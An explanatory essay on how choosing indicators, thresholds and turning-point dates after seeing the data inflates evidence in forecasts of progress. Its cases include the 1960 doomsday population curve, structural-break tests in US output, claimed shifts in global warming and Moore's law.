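# Pre-registering indicator thresholds and turning-point dates in forecasts of technological progress

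## What does it mean to fix a turning point in advance?

Technological forecasting means predicting how far and how fast a technology will develop. Many of its claims involve dates, such as claims that chips will reach a certain density by a given year, that progress in artificial intelligence sped up or stalled in a particular year, or that someone predicted the change. Such a claim is weak if its author chose the measure, the years and the date after looking at the data, because someone with that much freedom can find a dramatic date in almost any series. Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing all three beforehand and recording them where others can check. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome before treating anyone.

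A forecast of world population is a good first case because it fixed more in advance than most forecasts do, and its date has just arrived.

### A forecast for Friday, 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering the period from the time of Christ to 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

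They began from ordinary growth, where a population N rises at the rate dN/dt = aN. If a stays constant, the result is an exponential curve. Biologists usually let a fall as a population gets more crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues tried the opposite for humans, on the ground that people communicate, form coalitions and hold off the hazards of nature together, so that a larger population might grow faster. They set a = a₀N^(1/k), which leads to

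$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

The bottom of that fraction shrinks to zero at the date t₀, so N becomes infinite then. (An exponential grows forever but never does this.) The authors chose the constants by least squares, the standard method of making the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible, and got

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

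A point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in mid-November. November 13 was also von Foerster's birthday. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke. The paper's margin was 5.5 years either way, roughly spring 2021 to spring 2032.

At the start of 2025, the time left is 2026.87 − 2025 = 1.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, that is about 1.86, so the formula gives 179 billion divided by 1.86, or about 96 billion people. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports a United Nations estimate of 8.2 billion for 2024. Even if t₀ is moved to the latest date its margin allows and the other constants stay the same, the formula still gives about 25 billion for 2025.

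But the failure took a long time to show. For each year in which the population passed a round billion, the table gives the formula's value at the start of that year.

| Year | Population reached (billions) | Formula (billions) | Population relative to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | +7% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | +14% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | +7% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 | −10% |
| 2011 | 7 | 11.6 | −40% |
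| 2022 | 8 | 37.3 | −79% |

For three decades the population was above the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation was relatively accurate through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and began to lose accuracy around 1993, about when the population fell below the curve.

### What the authors fixed, and what they left open

Von Foerster and colleagues committed to an equation, a set of data, a fitting method, a date and a margin in a journal issue anyone can look up. But they didn't say what would count as failure before 2026, or over which years a reader should judge the curve.

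Nobody set a tolerance for the formula in 1960, and the choice between two reasonable-looking ones changes the date of its failure by decades. If the formula fails once the population strays more than 10% from it, it had failed by 1974, because the population had grown too fast. With a tolerance of 15%, it still held in 1974 and 1999 and failed at some point before 2011.

The choice of quantity matters at least as much. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years left, so about 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.5% in 1987. IBTimes UK puts the peak of the actual growth rate in 1963, while Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts it in 1970. Either way, the actual rate then fell while the rate implied by the formula kept rising. Someone who scored the forecast on growth rates would have had serious doubts by the 1970s, but someone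 who scored it on population size could have gone on thinking it was good until the 1990s, because the actual population was above the curve and the curve took years to catch up.

This bears on the praise that the equation still gets. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) credits it with having come closer than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s. That may well be so, but the period ends just before the trouble starts, and nobody set it in advance. It is also a period in which the formula's one distinctive feature, growth that keeps accelerating, hardly mattered. Start from 3 billion in 1960, add a plain 2% a year, and the result is 4.0 billion in 1974 and 5.1 billion in 1987, which is closer than the doomsday curve in both years. (The 2% comes from hindsight too, so this is no triumph for the exponential. It only means that the head counts of those decades could not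 tell the two curves apart.)

Other people checked the forecast at times they chose themselves. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms also reported that the population was ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

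The subtitle of the 1960 paper makes the claim conditional: the population approaches infinity only if growth keeps to the pattern of the previous two thousand years. On that reading, the paper made a projection, which states what follows if a trend continues, and no fall in birth rates can refute it. A defender could say that the warning was heeded, since the paper proposed cutting the birth rate by about half and IBTimes UK puts the present rate at less than half its 1960 level. Yet von Foerster and colleagues also wrote, with "considerable confidence", that the principle behind their curve would hold for at least three more generations, which sounds like a forecast. Because the paper left the question open, a reader in 2026 can pick whichever reading suits.

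### The terms, with examples

An *indicator* is a measured quantity chosen to represent progress. World population was the indicator in 1960. For computer chips it might be transistors per chip, and for AI the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). A *threshold* is the value that a forecast says the indicator will or will not reach, such as ten billion people. A *window* is the period whose data are used to fit a trend or score a forecast. The doomsday curve was fitted over a window of nearly two thousand years, but the praise for it is based on a window of about thirty.

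A *turning point*, or *breakpoint*, is the date at which a trend is said to change its slope or level. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) puts one in 1693, when he says a slow pattern of growth gave way to a much faster one. Identifying a change requires a *baseline trend*, the line fitted to earlier data. Yakovenko's baseline runs from 10,000 BCE to 1700, and if population had continued to follow it, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. The *slope ratio* is the rate of progress after a breakpoint divided by the rate before it, so a ratio of one means no change. Yakovenko finds that growth quadrupled in speed around 1693, which gives a slope ratio of about four.

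*Pre-registration* means recording a forecast and its scoring rules, with a verifiable date, before anyone can know the outcome. The *resolution rule* is a written rule for judging the forecast against a named source, for instance "right if the United Nations estimate for mid-2030 is above 8.5 billion". That example is incomplete because the United Nations revises its series. A careful rule also specifies the *data vintage*, the version of the series as it stood on a given day. Yakovenko notes that the World Bank's recent totals run slightly below those of the United Nations, so a forecast could be right on one series and wrong on the other if the total is near the threshold. A *hindcast* tests a forecasting method on past data that its author could already have seen, as when someone in 2026 checks a new population formula against the twentieth century.

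The last few terms come from AI. A *harness is* the software, tools and budget used to run a model on a test. A model allowed to run code and try ten times will usually outscore the same model answering once from memory, so a forecast of "90% on this benchmark" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of time horizons. If a model succeeds at half of the programming tasks that take a professional two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, however quickly the model works. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A forecaster can use ECI scores to draw one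 trend through models from different years. If the best ECI score rose by five points a year before some date and ten points a year after it, the slope ratio at that date is two.

### Three kinds of claim

Dated claims about progress come in three kinds, and people often slide from one to another without saying so.

The simplest kind of pre-registered forecast says that an indicator will reach a threshold by a given date. For example, the 1960 formula has world population passing ten billion during 2008, eighteen years before its doomsday date. Von Foerster and colleagues never stated this as a prediction. If they had, a single population count would have shown it to be wrong, since the population only passed seven billion in 2011.

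A claim that a trend will change its slope at a given date is harder to score, since it needs data from both sides of the date and an agreed baseline. Yakovenko predicts that world population will stop growing in 2030 and then decline, whereas the United Nations, according to IBTimes UK, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It won't be possible to decide between these forecasts in 2030, because Yakovenko's curve falls by only about 1% in the five years after its peak, and a short dip could have other causes. His forecast can be tested much sooner against its predicted maximum, which is 8.23 billion on World Bank figures. The World Bank put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. The latest billion took eleven years to add, and at that pace the population would pass his maximum about two years later.

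Then there are turning points that somebody names afterwards. When did humanity leave the doomsday curve?

- *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) has the divergence starting in the 1960s.
- Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, say that it had become evident to critics since the late 1970s, though their own analysis puts the crossover about six decades ago.
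- MacEachern's date is around 1993.
- *End of the world in 2026?* and Yakovenko both say around 2000.
- *Hominid evolution* (2010), which prefers a somewhat later doomsday, found no clear deviation at all.

These dates can all be valid descriptions of the past. They differ depending on whether one looks at head counts or growth rates, which version of the curve one uses and how large a gap one ignores. But it is a mistake to treat one of them as if somebody had predicted it, or as if the data had offered only one candidate. A search through many possible dates can also find a break where there is none.

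### Why a hindcast is weaker evidence than a forecast

A successful forecast is weaker evidence for a formula if a worthless formula would probably have succeeded too. Suppose a sound formula has an 80% chance of landing within 10% of the next decade's figure, and a worthless one has a 20% chance. A hit then multiplies the odds that the formula is sound by four. But if the author sees the decade's data first and quietly drops every formula that misses, every published formula will fit, sound or not, and a hit leaves the odds roughly unchanged. Real hindcasts fall somewhere between these two cases, and readers usually can't tell where, because authors rarely report the formulas they dropped.

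In a hindcast in their 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, given their equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that the estimate settles down as data accumulate, but it could still settle on a wrong date. Doomsday had not happened, so they could only measure these errors against the date they had fitted themselves. Charlemagne also did not have the equation, which they chose with the later data in front of them.

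Three constants reproduced 24 estimates across nearly two millennia with a typical error of about 7%, which is not easy to do by fiddling. That fit is some evidence that growth really had been faster than exponential, but it is much weaker evidence for the date. Johansen and Sornette, with data up to about 2000, moved the critical date to 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko reports that they also tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as end dates and got usable fits with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, even a date around 2100 fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues explain that when the data lie far from the singularity, the fitted constants carry large errors even though the curve appears to match.

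Hindcasts are useful mostly for ruling methods out, since a method that fails to match the past even when the data are already known is suspect. Yakovenko can reject the standard levelling-off curve for early population on these grounds, because growth after 3000 BCE sped up when that curve predicts it should have slowed. His own work includes both a hindcast and a forecast. He fits the hyperbola to the years 1700 to 2000, then adds a correction that bends it away from infinity. The corrected curve closely follows the counts up to 2023, which he had seen before he wrote the correction, and predicts a peak in 2030, which he has not seen.

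## How does picking the date afterwards create a turning point that is not there?

Yakovenko dated his turning point to 1693 after seeing the whole series, as anyone dating a past change must. But the same procedure produces a date even when nothing changed. If you add random noise to each point on a straight line and search for the year in which the slope seems to change most, you will always find one, and it will usually look more convincing than it should.

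### A straight line with one bend

The simplest model of a turning point is a line that bends once:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\cdot\max(0,\;t-\tau) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here y is the indicator's value at time t, a is its level at time zero, b is its slope before the turning point, and τ (tau) is the date of the turning point. max(0, t − τ) is zero until τ and then counts the years since, so c is the change in slope at τ. If c is zero, there is no turning point. The noise term, ε, covers whatever pushes the indicator up or down for a while without changing the trend. For example, if an indicator rises by 2 points a year until 2015 and by 3 points a year after that, then b is 2, c is 1, and the slope ratio, (b + c)/b, is 1.5.

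To test whether c is zero, an analyst computes T, the estimate of c divided by its standard error. The standard error is the typical size of the error that noise causes in the estimate. If c is zero and the analyst chose τ before seeing the data, T falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time when the data series is long, which is why 1.96 is the usual cutoff.

Now suppose that the analyst calculates T for every possible date and reports the largest. Even with no real turning point, each date has a 5% chance of passing the 1.96 threshold by luck, so the chance that the largest T passes is higher than 5%.

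Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large the test statistic must be after such a search to count as evidence of a change. The ordinary theory fails because, if there was no change, c is zero and the bend drops out of the equation whatever the date τ. There is then no true date to find, and the best-fitting date is where the noise happened to bend the line most.

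His tables cover a slightly different case, a shift in the average level of a series, and give the bar for T squared, which is 3.84 (1.96 squared) for a date fixed beforehand. Andrews (2003), a correction with the same title, recalculated the tables using 100,000 simulations, ten times as many as before. The right-hand column below shows the square root of his figure.

| Dates searched | 5% bar for T squared | Bar for T, ignoring its sign |
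|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed beforehand | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| Middle fifth of the record | 6.40 | 2.53 |
| Middle half | 7.87 | 2.81 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 2.95 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 | 3.02 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 3.12 |

Even searching only the middle fifth of the record for a turning point calls for considerably stronger evidence before claiming one. Analysts usually leave out the two ends because a few points there can produce almost any slope. This makes it hard to test whether progress has just sped up, since the most recent data are always at one end.

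A bend in a trend needs its own bar, which is usually set by simulation. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) did this for the bend model above in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*. They fitted an unbroken line to global temperatures from 1970 to 2023, then estimated the size of the noise and how much of it carries over from one year to the next. Next, they generated 100,000 artificial records with the same line, the same kind of noise and no bend. For each record, they calculated T at every date in the middle 80% and kept the largest value. Only 5% of these maxima were above 3.108, so that became the bar. For a date fixed beforehand, the bar in a record of that length is 2.007.

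Simulation is often safer even where a table exists. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) reports that Andrews's tabulated critical values work poorly when the variables are very persistent or when the noise varies in size over time. Many measures of technological progress probably have both problems.

### Did American growth break in 1973?

Economists argued about this for years over US output. They first asked whether a recession permanently lowers output. If it does, each shock moves output to a new path for good, and economists say the series has a *unit root*. If it doesn't, output gradually returns to its old trend line. In 1982 Nelson and Plosser examined 14 American economic series and found a unit root in 13.

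Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that when a series always returns to its trend but the trend breaks once, Nelson and Plosser's test can fail to reject a unit root, which would mean that every shock is permanent. He therefore allowed one break in each series, placing a sudden drop at the crash of 1929 in the Nelson and Plosser data and a change of slope at the oil shock of 1973 in postwar quarterly output. With those breaks included, he could reject the unit root for 11 of the 14 series and for postwar output.

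Perron treated both dates as given from outside the data, like the date of an earthquake, and he acknowledged that his conclusion depended on this. But economists in the 1980s already knew that growth had slowed after the 1973 oil shock. That slowdown made 1973 a natural date to test, and it is in the same data that the test uses.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how much picking the date afterwards matters. He took quarterly figures for US gross national product (GNP, the total output of the country's residents) from 1948 to 1987 and tested for a break at each of 154 possible dates. His F statistic measures how much better a line fits the data when its level and slope can both change at the break date. According to standard tables, F is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.1.

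He then built 1,000 artificial histories of GNP with no break in them, using a model of the real series and random draws from its errors. Even for a date chosen in advance in the middle of the period, the threshold for declaring a break was 5.5, higher than in the standard tables, which are inaccurate for a series of this kind and length. When he picked the date in each history that looked most like a break, the threshold rose to 10.2. Both figures assume that GNP returns to a trend after a shock. If shocks to GNP are permanent, the threshold for a date picked this way is 12.7.

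The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for a break at the start of 1950. If someone had chosen that date before looking at the data, the probability of an F that high without a real break would have been about 0.5%. When the date is picked as the best of 154, the probability is over 40%. The evidence for a break in 1973 was even weaker, with an F of 3.17, which is just significant by the standard tables. If an economist picked 1973 as the best date between 1973 and 1978, data without a break would produce a higher F 40% to 60% of the time. If the search covered the whole of the 1970s, this would happen 60% to 75% of the time.

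Christiano also noticed that nobody can be certain how many dates such a search covered. A researcher may honestly report having looked at only a few dates around the oil shock, but the suggestion to look there may have come from a colleague who had seen the whole chart. The correct critical value then depends on how the colleague settled on that period, which statistics cannot recover. This is perhaps the best practical argument for writing the date down before the data exist.

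He admits that his own correction, which sets the bar high enough for the widest possible search, will miss many real breaks. He also mentions other events that could have started a new trend, including the tax cut of 1964 and the financial deregulation of the 1980s. Because a researcher could choose among several such events, the fact that one happened in a particular year is a weak reason for treating that date as given.

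Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, reanalysed the Nelson and Plosser series, searching for each break date instead of assuming it. Byrne and Perman (2006), in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, compare the results for 13 of the series. (The fourteenth seems to be unemployment, in which Nelson and Plosser had found no unit root.) By their count, Perron rejected the unit root for 10 of the 13, and Zivot and Andrews did so for only 3 of those 10: real GNP, nominal GNP and industrial production. Using critical values meant for very long series, Zivot and Andrews rejected the unit root for 6 of the 13, but the figure of 3 is more believable for records of this length.

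The three series for which Zivot and Andrews still rejected a unit root all measure output, which the crash of 1929 affected most, so it would be wrong to conclude that Perron had imagined his breaks. Their method has faults too. Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007), in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, point out that it allows for a break only if there is no unit root, although a series can have both. Lee and Strazicich, in *Break point estimation and spurious rejections with endogenous unit root tests*, found that such tests tend to place the break one period too early, where false rejections are most common. When Lumsdaine and Papell allowed two breaks per series in 1997, the number of rejections rose from 3 to 5. Each time economists changed the rules on breaks, they got a different number of series with a unit root from the same data.

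### Sixty ways to find something

An analyst can choose more than the date. Suppose someone wants to show that a technology has reached a turning point, and can choose among five indicators and four starting years for the trend. The vertical scale could be linear, logarithmic (where equal steps mean equal percentage changes) or relative to a ceiling, such as a perfect score. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible tests, before any search over dates.

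If nothing has changed, each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no change. The chance that 60 independent tests all do so is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one will falsely show a change. An analyst can make this mistake honestly by trying a few charts, noticing that one looks striking, and writing about that one.

The real figure is lower because the tests overlap. A trend from 2010 and a trend from 2012 share most of their data, so noise that causes a false alarm in one test will probably cause one in the other. If all 60 tests were identical, the chance of a false alarm would be 5%. In Christiano's artificial histories, the tests overlapped only partly. He gave each of his 154 dates a bar that was correct for that date alone. If the tests had been independent, practically every history would have produced a false alarm. The actual rate was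 65% to 72%, about what 20 to 25 independent tests would give. For the 24 quarters from 1973 to 1978, the rate was 17% to 20%, about what four independent tests would give.

Overlap between tests also makes false alarms cluster. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 60 tests produce three on average, whether or not they overlap. If overlap means that fewer sets of tests contain any false alarm, the sets that do must contain more of them on average. An analyst who finds a turning point in 2015 on one indicator may then find it on four others and call the result robust, although the same few unusual years could explain all five.

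A crude correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 60 tests, this raises the threshold for T from 1.96 to about 3.34. But the correction requires knowing how many tests were run, and an analyst who stopped at the first good chart may never have counted.

Smoothing the data can make this problem worse. In 1927 the economist Eugen Slutsky took random digits from lottery draws and replaced each one with the sum of ten neighbouring digits. The result rose and fell in long waves, and one stretch closely resembled a chart of English business cycles. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so the correlation between them is 0.9 and the curve changes slowly. Ordinary random noise crosses its average about every two steps. In a ten-term average of normally distributed noise, the crossings are about seven steps apart, so a full swing up and down takes around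 fourteen steps.

Each of those swings has a top and a bottom that someone could mistake for a turning point. Forecasters who plot twelve-month averages are doing what Slutsky did. Sceptics have suspected the same of the long waves that some economists see in prices and output. Smoothing can also occur naturally. The oceans respond slowly to changes in the weather, so a warm year tends to be followed by another. Statisticians call this carry-over *autocorrelation*.

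### A pause and a surge in global temperature

People have claimed many turning points in the Earth's average surface temperature, including, within a generation, both a pause in warming after 1998 and a surge in the last decade or so. Statisticians have checked these claims with unusual care.

The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so. A trend line that starts in 1998 therefore starts high, which makes the following years look flat. Several research groups attributed the slowdown to changes in the Pacific or to volcanic eruptions. But as Beaulieu and colleagues recount, three studies, including Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), searched the temperature record for changes in slope and found none around 1998. Another study treated 1998 as a date known in advance, which reduces the evidence needed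 to detect a change, and still could not distinguish the trends before and after it.

Two choices made the pause easier to see. One is to let the line jump at the turning point instead of just bending, so that the second segment can start at a hot year's high temperature. The other is to ignore autocorrelation and treat each warm year as independent evidence. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately made both choices with the HadCRUT temperature record, they got a new segment beginning in 2000 and an acceleration in 2012. Both disappeared once they allowed for autocorrelation.

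The same methods do find a turning point when the change is large. Beaulieu and colleagues detected a change around 1970 in all four of the temperature records they used. In HadCRUT, the warming rate rose sixfold, from 0.003 °C to 0.018 °C a year. The date of the change is less certain than the change itself, because the estimate is 1973 if the trend lines before and after must meet, and 1963 if there may be a jump between them.

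The best-fitting date for a warming surge in HadCRUT between 1970 and 2023 was 2012. Warming ran at about 0.019 °C a year before that date and 0.029 °C a year after it, an increase of 53%. But the test statistic T was only 1.53, below both the 3.108 threshold for a date found by searching and the 2.007 threshold for a date named in advance. To pass the threshold for a date found by searching, the later slope had to be 107% higher than the earlier one. With the same standard error, a date named in advance would have required an increase of about 70%.

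Beaulieu and colleagues suggest taking such a date from satellite measurements or climate models, as long as these indicate it independently of the temperature record. The date when a new rule cuts the sulphur in ships' fuel would also work, because sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and the date is public beforehand.

A surge could have happened even if tests haven't detected it. A change of 35% around 2010 would only become detectable in about 2035. The temperature in 2023 was in the top 1% of what the existing trend and its noise would predict. One extreme year is weak evidence about the slope, but it's a fair reason to keep looking.

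Beaulieu and colleagues also calculated how large a surge would have to be, for each possible starting year, to be detectable in each year up to 2040. Rebecca Killick, a co-author, described this in Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds* as a benchmark for later claims. In effect, they had published a threshold in advance, and someone soon made a claim that could be tested against it.

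Foster and Rahmstorf, two of the three researchers who rejected the pause in 2017, now report in *Global warming has accelerated significantly* (2026) that warming has sped up. newmobility.news' *One more warning* (2026) gives their rates as about 0.2 °C per decade from 1970 to 2015 and about 0.35 °C per decade since, which is 1.75 times as fast. According to JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, the acceleration is more than 98% certain in every dataset they examined. They used both a smoothly curving trend and a line with a bend whose date they estimated from the data, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015*.

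On the raw temperatures, Foster and Rahmstorf's surge would miss the threshold from 2024. A surge starting in 2015 needed a slope of 0.044 °C a year to be detectable by 2024, and theirs is 0.035 °C. But they first estimated how much of each year's warmth came from El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun, and subtracted it from the temperatures. This leaves less noise, so the same change in slope gives a larger T. The threshold required the slope to rise by about 0.025 °C a year, and they found a rise of about 0.015 °C. The required rise shrinks in proportion to the noise, so the adjustment would have to remove about two fifths of the noise for their surge to pass the same test.

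The adjustment is a free choice, but a better one than most, because nobody invented the method to produce this result. Foster and Rahmstorf had used the same approach in 2011 and found no acceleration, and Beaulieu and colleagues had said in 2024 that removing El Niño could allow earlier detection. Lenssen (2026), a climate scientist who thinks the methods generally sound, notes in *How robust is our accelerometer?* that some natural variation remains in the adjusted series and that the tests ignore the uncertainty in the adjustment. The stated certainty is therefore probably too high.

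The climate models Lenssen also examined warm on average by 0.18 °C per decade from 2000 to 2012 and by 0.30 °C from 2013 to 2025, though the individual runs overlap a good deal. This gives the acceleration some support from outside the temperature record. In Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, one scientist sees widespread agreement that warming has detectably accelerated, while Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is less sure. On balance, warming has probably sped up, but the evidence for 2015 as the turning point is much weaker because that date comes from the same data as the acceleration.

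As with the doomsday equation, there was disagreement over what counts as a forecast. Lenssen describes the 2026 paper as predicting that warming will reach 1.5 °C by about 2030. Foster replied below the article that this was not a prediction, only a statement of what follows if the pace of the last decade continues.

### Testing a fixed date again and again

Researchers tested for a change in the rate of warming in 2011, 2017, 2024 and 2026, and each new record year makes another test more likely. Repeated testing is a separate kind of search, because someone who chose the indicator, scale and date years ago can still find a false turning point by testing every month and stopping at the first positive result.

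In the simplest case, an analyst collects data in equal batches and, after each batch, tests whether the average so far differs from zero. Suppose there is no real effect, but the analyst reports one whenever the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one test, about 14% after five, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. It rises slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it approaches 100% if the analyst keeps testing indefinitely.

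In 1996 the econometricians Chu, Stinchcombe and White published a way to monitor a series without this problem. It starts with a past period in which the trend was stable. As each new observation arrives, the analyst checks whether a running measure of the series' deviation from that trend has crossed a boundary. The three econometricians set the boundary so that, if the trend doesn't change, the total chance of crossing it is 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

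A boundary of this type works as follows. From the start of the record, add up the gaps between the indicator and its baseline trend. Divide the sum by the size that noise alone would typically give it. Let r be the length of the record so far divided by the length of the stable history, so that r equals 1 on the day the watching begins. The alarm goes off when the result, ignoring its sign, exceeds

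$$\sqrt{7.78 + \ln r}$$

The threshold is 2.79 on the first day. If the analyst starts with ten years of stable history, it rises to 2.91 after ten more years, when the record has doubled, and to 3.18 when the record is a hundred years long. It has to keep rising because each new month gives the analyst another chance to see a turning point that is not there, but it can rise slowly because each month adds so little to the existing record.

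A critical value of 2.79 or more delays detection, because a real change has to be larger or last longer before the test detects it, and a late change has to outweigh many years of ordinary data. Repeated testing suits people who must act as soon as something happens, such as an engineer watching a machine. Someone who only wants to know whether a forecast was right can name the test date along with the turning point, run the test once, and keep the critical value at 1.96.

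## Which famous cases of foresight depend on choices made afterwards?

A forecaster who names a turning point and a test date gets one chance to be right. Most celebrated forecasts had no test date, so admirers and critics have scored them many times, often by terms the forecaster never set. Comparing the original forecast with the version people now credit shows which terms changed.

### Moore's law

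In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a single chip would hold. His indicator was narrower than most people remember. A chip with few components wastes the cost of its package, and a chip with very many is likely to contain a defect, so at any time there is some number of components at which each one costs least. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and wrote that it was doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components by 1975. (Sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959 make 65,536.)

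This comes close to a pre-registered forecast, since it gives an indicator, a threshold and a date in a magazine anyone can look up. But it doesn't specify how far off the result can be and still count as correct, or how to decide which chip to measure.

Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, reviewed the forecast in 1975. Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that the indicator had changed, because Moore now plotted the most complex chips available, whatever their cost per component. His data point for 1975 was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which Intel soon stopped making. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but used about 64,000 in his calculations. Depending on which of the three numbers is used, the forecast was right, one doubling short or two doublings short. It failed if held strictly to its threshold, since Tuomi finds no chip from 1975 with 65,000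 components, and Intel's first 64-kilobit memory came out in 1979. The forecast still did well on growth, because even the lowest count, 16,384, implies a doubling about every 14 months since 1965.

The 1975 paper contains better foresight than the 1965 one, though fewer people mention it. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) forecast a turning point and gave a reason for it. He estimated that since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and that finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling required about 65,000-fold. The remaining factor of about 100 had come from what he called device and circuit cleverness, such as wasting less of the surface on the gaps between components. He thought such cleverness could add at most another factor of four.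 He wrote that the rate might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

His numbers support this. Growth of 640-fold in 16 years is a doubling every 21 months, so the two remaining causes give close to the two-year rate without cleverness. But the Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that the newer data contained more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memories. Part of the slowdown may therefore have come from a change in the mix of chips.

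Moore also expected chips with several million components within ten years. By the mid-1980s Intel had developed a one-megabit memory, which has about two million components if each bit needs a transistor and a capacitor. Intel's 80386 processor had 275,000 transistors. A reader could call this forecast nearly right based on the memory chip, or off by a factor of ten based on the processor.

The version that most people know, a doubling every 18 months, is in neither paper. Tuomi reports that Moore later told an interviewer, "I never said 18 months." By Moore's account, a colleague at Intel got that figure by combining the two-year rule with the rising speed of processors. In 2002 Intel's website attributed the 18-month figure to the 1965 article, whereas Intel's *Moore's Law graph* gives the yearly doubling that Moore wrote. The quantity that was supposed to double also changed.

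| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years, by about 1980 | 32-fold |
| Popular version, 1980s | Transistors per chip | 18 months | About 100-fold |
| Popular version, 1990s | Processing power, or computing power at a fixed price | 18 months | About 100-fold |

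These differences are large enough to test. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months from the 1971 figure would give about 1.5 billion, about 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years would give 52 million, which is close. The price version does worse than the two-year rule. In studies available around 1990, the quality-adjusted price of computing fell by 20% to 30% a year, halving every two to three years.

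Someone can also make a chart smoother by choosing how to date chips and which ones to plot. Memory chips with 16 kilobits became available in 1976, but Tuomi says that their shipments would justify placing them in 1983, seven years later. In 1998 Intel replaced a Celeron processor of 7.5 million transistors with one of 19 million within a few months, which appears as a sudden jump on a chart of transistor counts. The increase came mainly from moving memory onto the same piece of silicon.

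Tuomi concludes that Moore's law was never valid, but he looked at the data before choosing where to divide it into periods. He finds that transistor counts on Intel processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 arrived, and every 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families, which suggests that growth was slowing. His chart stops just before the chips with built-in memory, whose transistor counts rose very quickly. Over the whole period from 1971 to 2000, the doubling time was 24.5 months.

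Moore's law still describes a long, steep exponential trend, with a doubling time near two years for Intel's processors over three decades. It is less clear how much of this was foresight. Mollick (2006) describes how companies turned predictions based on the law into production goals, then treated the results as confirmation of the law. A forecast that an industry adopts as its schedule can come true even if it wasn't likely beforehand.

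### Kurzweil's milestones and his score

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, argues that technological progress speeds up in a regular way and will become extraordinarily fast by the middle of this century, an event he calls the singularity. Some of his evidence in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) comes from charts of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The charts plot how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line that seems to run into our own time.

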